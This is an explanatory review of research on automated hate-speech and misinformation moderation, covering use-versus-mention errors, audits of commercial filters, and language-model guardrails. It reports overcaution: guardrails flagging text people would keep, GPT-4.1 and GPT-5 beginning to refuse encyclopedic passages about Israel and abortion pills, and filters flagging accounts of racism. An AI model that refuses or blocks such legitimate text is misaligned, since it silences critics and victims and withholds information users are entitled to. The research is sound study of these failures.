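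*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how often software gets this wrong. The posts about greed above are one of the pairs it used.

### Paired posts and rebuttals

The researchers took hateful posts from two existing collections, each post paired with a rebuttal by a human expert. They did the same for misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, with replies taken from social media or written by recruits. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words that a post shared with its rebuttal averaged 3.44 words. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 texts and found that every original post used the harmful language and every rebuttal mentioned it.

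Each text then went through two tasks. In one, three OpenAI language models (GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5) decided whether the text "used" or "mentioned" hateful or false language, with both terms defined in the prompt. In the other, an ordinary moderation task, the same models and several widely used classifiers, including Perspective, labeled the text as hateful or not, or as misinformation or not. A perfect filter would flag every original post and none of the rebuttals.

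The hate speech test was small. Its error rates are all whole multiples of 1/90, which implies about 90 hateful posts and 90 rebuttals. The table includes the uncertainty range Gligorić and colleagues give for each rate of wrongly flagged rebuttals.

| System | Rebuttals wrongly flagged | Range | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instruct version | 26% | 17–34% | 13% |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24% | 14–34% | 78% |
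| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% | 12–28% | 37% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 18% | 10–25% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11% | 5–17% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 4–14% | 20% |
| Perspective, insult score | 4% | 1–8% | 61% |

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8 rebuttals and GPT-3.5-turbo 10, a difference too small to show which is better. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 18, and the gap between it and GPT-4 is more likely to be real, although their ranges overlap slightly. Perspective also missed more than a third of the hateful posts. Raising its threshold would spare some rebuttals but miss more hateful posts. The insult score shows the same tradeoff, flagging only 4 rebuttals but missing 55 of the 90 hateful posts.

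These rebuttals were probably easier to recognize than most because experts wrote them in full sentences and a civil tone, while ordinary users write more hastily and rudely. The civil tone also meant that flagging a rebuttal was a mistake under a toxicity rule as well as a hate speech rule. The study tested only counter-speech, so its error rates are at best a rough guide for news reports and personal testimony, which contain mentions for the same reason.

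### What the filters were reacting to

GPT-4 mistook 20% of the rebuttals of hate for uses of hateful language, more than twice the share it labeled hateful when moderating. To see whether the first error leads to the second, Gligorić and colleagues compared how often GPT-4 wrongly flagged rebuttals in each group. It flagged 15.8% of those in which it had missed the mention and 4.5% of those in which it had recognized it.

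Those two figures combine hate speech and misinformation, and most of the evidence comes from misinformation, where the rates were 16.0% and 4.2%. For hate speech alone they were 12.5% and 6.9%, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The instruct version of GPT-3.5 made more mistakes, so the pattern in hate speech is easier to see. It flagged 53% of the rebuttals when it had missed the mention and 10% when it had not. Even a clear gap doesn't prove that missing the mention causes the wrong flag, because an oddly worded rebuttal could confuse a model on both tasks.

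The error rate also depended on the group under discussion. GPT-3.5-turbo wrongly flagged 14.2% of rebuttals of hatred against Jews, but only 0.4% of rebuttals of hatred against migrants. It also caught 98% of the hateful posts about Jews and only 54% of those about migrants. The model seems to have treated the subject itself as a warning sign when posts were about Jews, but not when they were about migrants. But it could catch most hate with fewer wrong flags. For disabled people, it caught 96% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 4% of the rebuttals.

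Quotation marks, the clearest sign of a mention, didn't help GPT-4 recognize rebuttals. Only seven of the 90 rebuttals of hate contained them, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged two of those seven, compared with six of the other 83. Seven is too few to prove anything, but the misinformation test showed the same pattern, with wrong flags on 25% of the rebuttals that had quotation marks and 9.8% of the others. One likely reason is that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language, since the quotation marks distance them from it. If this pattern holds more widely, reporters would be more likely to be wrongly flagged, because their job requires them to quote exactly.

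In the misinformation test, GPT-4 was more likely to wrongly flag rebuttals that contained words such as "vaccine", "gene" and "mRNA", while words such as "fake", "lying" and "misleading" were associated with correct decisions. It made fewer errors when the writer condemned the claim loudly than when the writer calmly corrected it. A toxicity filter would then be more likely to flag a critic who responded by writing more harshly, because it scores harsh language higher.

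### Teaching the distinction

Gligorić and colleagues tested three additions to a basic GPT-4 prompt, which contained a one-sentence definition of hateful content and a request for a label. One was a set of five labelled examples, three hateful posts and two rebuttals. Another was an instruction that text is not hateful if it quotes, refers to or paraphrases hate speech in order to counter it. The last combined the examples and the instruction and added a request to reason step by step, deciding whether the language was used or mentioned before choosing a label.

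GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of rebuttals of hate. Adding the examples to the prompt reduced this to 5.0%, adding the instruction reduced it to 5.4%, and adding both reduced it to 1.6%. With both, the share of hateful posts that GPT-4 caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. For misinformation, adding both reduced wrong flags from 10.2% to 4.2%, and the share of false posts caught fell from 92.0% to 89.6%. The hate speech percentages fit a drop from 23 wrong flags to 4, so this comparison probably used more rebuttals than the 90 in the main test, but the number of errors is still small.

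The combined prompt reduced detection more in the weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Its wrong flags on rebuttals of misinformation fell by 73%, but it also caught 27% fewer of the false posts. For hate speech, the drop in detection was about 4%.

The drawback for GPT-4, mild in this test, may also be worse on a live platform. If a filter exempts mentions, people who want to spread hate can write "some people say that" before a slur, or pretend to be shocked by a slogan they approve of. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that writers can use mentions to hide what they mean, but none of the hateful posts in the sample their annotators checked contained a mention. The test therefore shows how well the prompt protects sincere critics, but provides very little evidence about how easily insincere ones could exploit it.

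### Counter-speech that is itself abusive

A more basic objection is that some counter-speech deserves to be flagged. Gligorić and colleagues write that counter-speech should be permissible "by definition", because it opposes harmful narratives. That is easy to accept for civil rebuttals by experts. A survey, *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), gets a similar result by defining counter-speech as "non-aggressive", which excludes the angry replies that cause most of the difficulty.

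Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied replies in 104 Reddit communities devoted to hate. They used a language model, Llama 3.3, to label replies to newcomers who had posted hate speech, and told it to count even hostile or insulting replies as counter-speech if they spoke out against attacks on identity groups. They then scored the replies for toxicity with Perspective. On average, counter-speech scored lower than hate speech, but 88% higher than replies that were neither, and more than four times as high as replies in ordinary communities.

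The researchers cited the experiment on use and mention as their reason for checking whether quoted abuse explained this. They deleted the block quotes from the counter-speech, replaced common slurs with the word "person", and scored it again, but the average scores hardly changed.

It is still unclear how much of the gap depends on Perspective. The check removed block quotes and a list of slurs, but a reply can repeat a hateful claim in its own sentence without using either. Most of the expert rebuttals in the paired test did this, and Perspective flagged a fifth of all the rebuttals. The check also left in identity terms and ordinary swearing, and Hickey and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may misjudge some dialects. The labels add some uncertainty too. When people checked 100 of the replies that the model had labelled counter-speech, about 81% were. If some of the other 19% were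 hate speech, they would have raised the average.

The 88% figure compares average toxicity scores, so it doesn't mean that 88% more replies were toxic. If ordinary replies had a hypothetical average of 0.20, counter-speech would average about 0.38, well below the study's 0.7 cutoff for a toxic reply.

Still, Perspective's errors can't explain the whole difference. The study's examples of counter-speech include "Says who" and a mild remark about generalizing, but also two plainly rude replies, "ok incel" and one that calls the other person a dipshit. Most likely, replies in these communities really are ruder when they oppose hate, but Perspective measures the difference badly. Communities built around hate are also an extreme setting, so people who answer a relative's remark on Facebook may well be more polite.

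Whether a flag on a rude rebuttal is a false positive depends on the rule the filter is meant to enforce. The reply "You're a racist idiot" is acceptable under a hate speech rule because it insults someone for an opinion, not a protected characteristic, so flagging it is a mistake. Under Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, the flag is arguably correct. A harassment rule may fall in between. When Gligorić and colleagues wrote, TikTok's principles protected "non-harassing counter speech" but banned "retaliatory harassment", and a single insult may or may not count as the latter. People whose rebuttals are flagged have the strongest complaint when a platform promises to remove hate speech but uses a toxicity score to find it.

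This mismatch seems to be common on real platforms. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested hate speech classifiers on tweets in several languages and found that the wrongly flagged tweets were mainly profane or aggressive ones that did not target a protected group. On average, these made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets that scored highest for hate. A rude rebuttal of racism can easily be such a tweet.

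The Reddit study also gives some idea of what platforms lose by removing counter-speech. It matched 16,513 sets of three similar newcomers who had all used hate speech. In each set, one got counter-speech in reply, one got a different reply, and one got none. Counter-speech made newcomers about 2 percentage points less likely to post elsewhere in the community, while a reply containing hate speech made them about 3 points more likely to. The effect of counter-speech held up when toxic replies were left out. For toxic replies alone, the estimate was too uncertain to show an effect in either direction, and those replies drew more hostility in the same thread. A filter that removes civil rebuttals therefore removes replies that appear to work slightly. The case for protecting insulting rebuttals has to rest on fairness and free expression, because the evidence that they improve anyone's behaviour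 is weak.

Members of a group often disagree about whether posts containing slurs against them should stay up. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQ and female annotators whether they would report posts containing slurs against their own groups. Agreement was 0.18 when annotators assumed the writer belonged to the group and 0.15 when they assumed the writer didn't, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. There were only 21 annotators, recruited through networks of AI researchers, so the results can't be generalized to their communities. But if such disagreement is widespread, any false positive rate for posts with slurs depends heavily on whose judgment the researchers count as correct.

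### Newer models

All the language models in the paired experiment are now several generations old, and Perspective is about to shut down. None of the later tests below repeats the comparison of matched posts and rebuttals, but several are relevant to it.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three small open models on HateCheck, a public set of short test sentences. The models had the most trouble with sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it. Even the best model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, got 94% of these wrong. GPT-4's error rate was 9%, perhaps because it is a much larger model and the HateCheck sentences put the hateful phrase at the centre of a very short text. A publisher that runs a small model to save money should expect results closer to Llama 3's than to GPT-4's.

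Large recent models do far better on HateCheck as a whole. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four of them, including DeepSeek and GLM, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on acceptable sentences) of 95.3% to 96.6%. Even if all their errors were wrong flags, they would have flagged less than 10% of the acceptable sentences. The rate could still be higher for counter-speech, and the models may have seen the sentences in training, since HateCheck has been public since 2021.

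Later evidence on prompts is mixed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that detailed written rules made every model it tested flag fewer randomly chosen posts from the social network Bluesky. Melis and colleagues found that telling the small model Mistral about exceptions, such as attacks on a person's ideas, cut its errors on misleading but acceptable sentences from 35% to 23%. More detailed definitions tended to increase Llama 3's errors on the same kind of sentence.

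Chance and Chang's *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) gives a reason for caution even when a prompt improves a model's score. They asked models to separate reclaimed slurs from hostile ones, a task that also depends on who is speaking and why. Adding definitions helped four of the six systems that could take them and made two worse. In ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, the definitions lowered the scores it gave both reclaimed and hostile posts, so it flagged fewer acceptable posts largely because it flagged fewer posts overall. Models that gave reasons also repeated the wording of the definitions whichever label they chose. Gligorić and colleagues' best prompt included worked examples and a reasoning step as well as definitions, which may be why it did better. It also had an easier task, since the text of a rebuttal usually shows which side the writer is on, while a reclaimed slur often doesn't.

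Most of this evidence is in English. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built similar test sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, had native speakers check them, and found that current models still struggled with counter-speech.

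## Audits of commercial services and language models as moderators

Publishers who don't build their own filter rely on services such as Perspective, whose model and training data they can't see. Outsiders can check such a service only by submitting text they choose and studying the output, which researchers call a black-box audit.

Buyers of commercial moderation services often have little evidence beyond audits of how well the services work. *SITO* (2026) audits a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, exploitation and abuse on platforms with young users. The vendor's documentation covered a different version of the model and gave no false positive rate for harmless text. Such a service can flag harmless messages, such as a victim's account of a scam that is already over.

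An auditor can count a service's mistakes on labelled sentences, or change one word in a sentence to see how that affects the score. The auditor can also take a sentence the service got wrong and hide each word in turn to see which ones raised the score.

### HateCheck

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) began by interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. Most had been targets of it themselves. Several worried about how moderation treats counter-speech, and one said that when people quote someone to call that person out, the system flags the quotation.

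The researchers turned these complaints and earlier findings into 29 tests. Eighteen contain forms of hate such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain acceptable sentences that look like hate, such as "I love immigrants", which is paired with "I hate immigrants". The researchers wrote sentence templates, filled them with the names of seven groups, and had five trained annotators check each sentence. If fewer than four annotators agreed with a sentence's intended label, the researchers dropped the template that produced it. That left 3,728 sentences, most of them under a dozen words long. The researchers left out jokes because the interviewees and earlier researchers didn't agree on when a joke is hateful.

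In December 2020 the team ran Perspective on the sentences, using its score for attacks on identity and a threshold of 0.5. A month later they tested SiftNinja, a commercial filter from Two Hat. The table shows the share of sentences that each service classified correctly.

| Type of sentence | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All acceptable sentences | 48.2% | 86.6% |
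| Rebuttals that quote hate | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Rebuttals that refer to hate without quoting it | 18.4% | 79.4% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Swearing aimed at nobody | 98.0% | 100.0% |

Perspective classified 77% of all the sentences correctly, but a filter that flagged everything would have scored 69%, because 69% of the sentences are hateful. SiftNinja seems to flag less criticism by mistake, but only because it flagged so little overall, missing 91% of the hateful sentences.

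Perspective could often recognize harmless swearing, but it did not reliably recognize harmless uses of slurs or hateful phrases. Its results on reclaimed slurs depended almost entirely on the word. It flagged all 51 sentences that contained a reclaimed form of the n-word or of a common slur against gay men, but only 7 of the 30 that contained "queer" or "bitch". Two versions of the openly available language model BERT, which the researchers trained on tweets, also misjudged about 70% of the rebuttals.

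Perspective wrongly flagged 84% of the rebuttals that quote hate in HateCheck, but in the paired experiment by Gligorić and colleagues, its toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the rebuttals. The 84% is a poor estimate for real replies because HateCheck's very short sentences are harder to classify and the two tests used different Perspective scores. The weakness does appear in real tweets, though. Among those that scored highest for hate in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, most of the wrong flags that weren't just for offensive language were on tweets that quoted or mentioned hate.

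A good result on HateCheck is less informative than a bad one because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, passing a test shows only that a filter lacks one particular weakness.

### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues used all three auditing methods in their 2025 study, *Lost in Moderation*. Between March and August 2024 they sent more than five million queries to five services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They drew the text from four collections, each about half hateful and half acceptable.

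The table gives results for two of the collections. HateXplain consists of short posts, many with explicit slurs. ToxiGen consists largely of sentences written by a language model, and its hate is mostly implicit, meaning it insults a group without slurs or open threats.

| Service | HateXplain: acceptable posts flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | ToxiGen: acceptable posts flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed |
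|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | about 54% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

The paper reports that OpenAI's service missed 33% of the hate speech in ToxiGen, but that can't be right if the service's overall accuracy was 70.3%, as the paper also reports. That accuracy implies it missed about 54%.

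The services did better on a set of longer news comments from Civil Comments, partly because the researchers kept only comments on which all the human labellers agreed. Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of the acceptable comments and missed 8.1% of the hateful ones. But if only 1% of the comments on a real site were hateful, about 89% of Amazon's flags would be wrong. Perspective flagged 3.3% of the acceptable comments, and about 81% of its flags would be wrong on such a site. Google's service flagged 58% of the acceptable comments, and more than 98% of its flags would be wrong.

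Google's results were worst for some minorities. ToxiGen contained 200 hateful and 200 acceptable sentences about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the acceptable ones. The audit may have inflated such numbers by using each service's highest score among the categories that fitted the data. A publisher that uses a single category would get fewer flags.

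### The words behind the wrong flags

To isolate the effect of identity terms, Hartmann and colleagues replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority, using 34 pairs of terms. This gave about 26,000 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,000 pairs of real ones. On average, "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24, so a sentence that scored 0.35 with the majority word would score 0.59 and cross a threshold of 0.5. The broader label "LGBTQ+" raised the score by only 0.05. Words for Latinos often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

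The likely cause is that identity terms appear mostly in insults in the training data, as Jigsaw found with Perspective. In HateXplain, 85% of the real sentences containing one of the neutral identity words were labelled as hate speech.

The third method hides words to measure how much each contributes to a score. The audit used Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. Take the two-word text "gay wedding", with invented scores:

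- Both words visible: 0.40
- Only "gay" visible: 0.50
- Only "wedding" visible: 0.10
- Both words hidden: 0.10

Revealing "gay" first raises the score by 0.40, from 0.10 to 0.50, and revealing it second raises the score by 0.30, from 0.10 to 0.40. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. "Wedding" adds nothing when it comes first and lowers the score by 0.10 when it comes second, so its value is −0.05. The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the scores for the full text and the hidden one. The number of combinations doubles with every extra word, so this part of the audit took more than a million queries, even though the researchers ran it only on posts from two collections that the services had misclassified.

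Identity terms were again among the words that pushed acceptable posts over the threshold. On ToxiGen, the top five for OpenAI's service included "gay", "Muslim" and "Chinese". Of the 50 groups of words that contributed most to Google's errors, 26 were identity terms. The lists also included words that people use to report abuse, such as "raped" for Google's service, "violence" for Microsoft's and "kill" for OpenAI's.

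Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 wrong flags and sorted them by type. Plain descriptive statements made up from 9% (Microsoft) to 35% (Google) of the errors. Neutral sentences that seemed to be flagged only for naming a group made up from 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft). Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9%, and reclaimed language for up to 10%.

These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags a rebuttal. If a collection contains little counter-speech, counter-speech will make up a small share of the errors even if the service flags every example. The readers also thought some of the "wrong" flags were right. For Perspective, they judged 13% of these posts to be hateful.

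### Removing too much and too little

A filter can be too strict with some posts and too lenient with others, because moving the threshold changes how many posts it flags but not the order in which it ranks them.

Suppose a service gives a toxicity score of 0.80 to "The speaker called gay people vermin" and 0.10 to a sentence claiming that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. (The scores are invented, but ToxiGen contains a sentence much like the second.) No threshold would make the filter keep the news report and remove the racist claim. A threshold between the two scores does the reverse, a higher one leaves up both, and one below 0.10 removes both.

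Auditors measure this ranking with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect filter scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. Perspective scored 83% on ToxiGen, although it caught only a quarter of the hate at the threshold the researchers used. A lower threshold would have caught much more, but it would also have wrongly flagged some acceptable posts. On HateXplain, Perspective scored 70%. Google's service scored 52%, so no threshold would have helped it much.

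All five services missed a lot of implicit hate. Hartmann and colleagues read 1,086 of the hateful texts the services missed, and between 19% and 28%, depending on the service, were implicit. Another 8% to 15% named the target group in an unusual way that the service apparently didn't recognize. Friendly words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful sentences. The services thus relied on certain words, so they can flag critics of hate who need those words and miss careful bigots who avoid them. They also flagged neutral text about LGBTQ people too often and were especially likely to miss coded hate against them.

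### Moderation by written policy

With Perspective closing, many publishers will turn to language models that apply a written policy. The model may return a label, often with a reason, or a number. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy and a post and estimates the probability that the post breaks the policy by comparing its scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". Other models have a list of forbidden categories fixed in training, so an operator can't simply rewrite the rule.

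Chance and Chang tested whether such systems can recognize reclaimed slurs. They audited four models built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat), with Perspective as a baseline. The test set had 100 posts for each of three slurs, the n-word, a slur against gay men and "bitch". At least five members of the community targeted by the slur had labelled each post, and by majority vote they judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses.

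A system that always answered "reclaimed" would therefore have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the highest score was 0.04. Results were best for "bitch", which many people outside the targeted group also use in a friendly sense. Models built for moderation performed about as well as the others.

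Better policies alone wouldn't have prevented some of these errors. LlamaGuard 3 misapplied its own hate category, which covers content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of a personal characteristic. It flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word at a high rate, though a friendly use between two Black users doesn't demean or dehumanize anyone.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because its makers designed it to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. The researchers had to treat "harmful request" as "derogatory". A platform that used WildGuard to screen posts would have the same mismatch.

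### Why the definitions changed so little

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped four systems and hurt Llama 3.1 and WildChat, but its effect on the models' written reasons was much more consistent. Without the definitions, the reasons mentioned features of the post, such as emoji, hashtags or a playful tone. With them, the models repeated the prompt's words "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" for all three slurs. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the prompt with definitions, became the most characteristic term in the models' reasons for calling uses of the n-word *derogatory*.

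Chance and Chang conclude that the models used the definitions more to explain their decisions than to make them. This is plausible, since the right decision usually depends on who wrote the post, which the model can't learn from a definition. It also makes the models' explanations a poor guide for users who want to appeal. Different models gave nearly interchangeable explanations, even though they often disagreed about the label.

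The experiment makes it hard to isolate the effect of the definitions. The community annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group. The prompt with definitions told the models to assume this too, but the basic prompt didn't, so some of the improvement may come from this instruction rather than the definitions. The paper also describes Omni-Moderation both as a service that returns scores and as a model that answered prompts in words, so Omni-Moderation's results with definitions need some caution. The sample is small, at 300 posts, and most of the models date from 2024.

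*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule matters. The researchers gave four models one narrow rule at a time. One rule covered offensive wording, with exceptions for mild, joking or quoted words. Another covered the writer's harmful intent, with exceptions for quotation, criticism and reporting.

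The researchers determined the correct answers by having another model, GPT-4.1, rate each text from 0 to 10 on six features, then applying a formula to the ratings. A text broke the intention rule if it scored above 3 for both harmful theme and approval of the harm, and its approval score exceeded its neutrality score by more than 2. A news report about a threat might score 8 for theme, 1 for approval and 9 for neutrality, and would pass, while a post cheering the threat on might score 8, 7 and 1, and would fail. Five people labelled 200 of the texts, and their majority label on the intention rule matched the formula's for 84% of them.

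On 20,000 news comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the comments that broke the wording rule, but its overall accuracy was only 63%, mostly because it flagged comments that did not break the rule. Under the intention rule, its accuracy rose to 91%, but it caught only 33% of the violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar results. The intention rule would protect critics far better, but the targets of disguised hostility would lose most of their protection.

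The models also had trouble telling the two rules apart. A comment with offensive words but no hostile purpose, for example, breaks only one of them. GPT-5.2 judged both rules correctly for 74% of the news comments that broke only one, but for only 41% of such texts in a collection that OpenAI had published for testing moderation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good overall score doesn't show that a model is applying the rule in its prompt.

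### Would people have kept the flagged text?

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of filter that language model developers use. Training-data filters remove text before a model learns from it. Guardrails check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. The study tested four training-data filters, two of them plain word lists, and three guardrails (LlamaGuard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard) on sentences from about 100,000 web pages.

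Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the training-data filters had flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails had flagged. These error rates are higher than usual because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and when two systems disagree, one must be wrong.

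As an invented example, suppose the other systems agree with 900 of a filter's 1,000 flags, and people would keep half of those 900 texts and 95 of the other 100. People would then keep 545 of the 1,000, or 54.5%, but a sample made up half of agreed flags and half of disputed ones would put the figure at 72.5%. The study's percentages are therefore probably too high for the filters' ordinary flags, but nobody can say by how much without knowing the true mix of agreed and disputed flags.

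The students also answered a different question than a platform's moderator would. They weighed the harm of keeping a text in a model's training data against the harm of losing it, and many reasonable people would have weighed those harms differently. The two students agreed 85% of the time, which is a score of only 0.46 after correcting for chance.

Only part of the flagged material was critical speech. The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence, given 76 times, was that it contained practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine warts. They wanted to keep 54 sentences for expressing a political view and 16 for being first-person testimony. One of the political sentences accused the Democratic Party of letting foreigners into the country to win votes. None of the training-data filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did.

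The systems in the study also flagged sentences about some groups more often than others. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The commercial audit swapped words within the same sentence, but this study compared different sentences, which may differ in more than the group they mention. At least one training-data filter had also already flagged every sentence. In the most extreme result, Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the sentences about Central Americans, but a list of sexual words also flagged 99% of them. The guardrail may have been reacting to the sexual vocabulary and not to the nationality.

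### Tests of 2026 models

The best evidence on current models comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, which ran HateCheck on four of them in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. A platform could afford to run these models on large volumes of text. All four come from Chinese companies, and none is among the strongest models on sale in late 2026.

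Filters have become much better at handling counter-speech. Of the 173 sentences that quote hate in order to denounce it, Perspective got 27 right in 2020, while MiniMax got all but 27 right. MiniMax's stated reasons for its errors showed that it had recognized the quotation marks but flagged the sentences anyway for repeating a derogatory phrase. GLM still had trouble with reclaimed slurs. It wrongly flagged 10.4% of the acceptable sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group, and eight of its 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs.

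All four models gave the same wrong answer on 26 sentences, and 24 of these were abuse aimed at an individual or at a group that hate speech rules don't protect, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck counts such abuse as acceptable, but the models flagged it. A platform using one of these models to enforce a hate speech rule could therefore remove crude insults against a minister, even though the rule allows them.

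The same models missed some plain hatred of women. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. They tended to describe "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but treated the same sentence about trans people as hate.

Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt didn't reliably close the gap. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about them that it had caught without the definition. Its stated reason was that immigrants weren't on the list. Anyone who writes a policy for such a model has to expect it to take omissions literally, even if it ignores something the policy does say.

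An audit can also go out of date when a service changes without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeats the same test at regular intervals. The system sends Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues to OpenAI's moderation service and asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat them. Because the text is encyclopedic, a flag or refusal is usually a response to the subject itself.

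The systems flagged or refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the material. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion pills, just as Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue anyone who sends the pills by mail. Dai and colleagues can show when each change began but not what caused it, and OpenAI had announced neither.

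## Posts about experiencing racism on a neighbourhood platform

Auditors mostly test filters on sentences written or collected for the purpose. In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) used real posts from a neighbourhood-based social network to study what happens when people tell their neighbours about being a target of racism.

The network was very probably Nextdoor. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Double Jeopardy* describes a $196,326 grant to two of the paper's authors, the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt and the computer scientist Dan Jurafsky, for six studies of Nextdoor. The studies examined, among other things, how users treat African Americans who post about discrimination and how such posts affect readers. Readers on a site like this live near the writer, so a post about a racist encounter on the writer's street may be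 about one of them.

### Five algorithms, one tendency

If a filter flags an account of racism more often than an invitation to a bake sale, it may simply be reacting to an unhappy post. In *Won't you be my neighbor?*, the dissertation that preceded the paper, Lee (2023) had access to millions of posts and compared accounts of racial discrimination with accounts of bad experiences unrelated to race. Both kinds of post are complaints, so a difference in how often they are flagged must have a cause other than the writer being upset.

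Lee and colleagues ran posts through five widely used moderation algorithms from major platforms, including the newest large language models at the time. The algorithms disproportionately flagged accounts of racism as toxic. A quirk in one company's training data is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the companies may well have trained on similar data. Language models have improved since 2024, and the 2026 results on HateCheck suggest the disparity may now be smaller.

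The same disproportion in flagging can mean very different amounts of harm. If software flags 2% of ordinary complaints and 4% of accounts of racism, 96% of the accounts of racism still get through. If it flags 30% and 60%, the ratio is the same, but only 40% get through. The researchers ran the software themselves, so their results don't show how many posts the neighbourhood network removed. The word "silenced" in the paper's title therefore goes further than the field study, which measured flagging.

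Part of the gap probably comes from identity terms, which raised scores in Jigsaw's early models and in the commercial audit. People can hardly describe racism without naming a race, and they may also quote what the other person said.

The problem is probably worse when the original insult was subtle. Rho (2024), in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, tries to distinguish microaggressions, which are everyday slights that convey disguised racism, from people's recollections of them. Suppose a man tells a Black colleague, with evident surprise, that she is very articulate. The remark contains nothing for a toxicity filter to catch. Her post about it will probably contain "Black", "white" and "racist", and may be angry, so the filter could well score her post as more toxic than his remark.

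Rho also cites reports that Facebook and Nextdoor removed Black users' accounts of racism, some through automated filtering and some through moderation. Users called the risk "Facebooking while Black", according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020). Its main example is Carolyn Wysinger, who in 2019 shared a poet's post about the actor Liam Neeson and added that white men were fragile. Facebook deleted her post as hate speech. Unlike the cases Lee and colleagues studied, her post made a generalization about a group rather than describing something that had happened to her. Better software would not have helped her much, because Facebook's rule protected white people as well as Black people, and a careful reviewer applying it literally could have made the same decision.

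### When the neighbours do the flagging

Lee and colleagues found that human users, like automated filters, disproportionately flagged accounts of racism for removal, although platforms often present human review as the way to correct a filter's mistakes.

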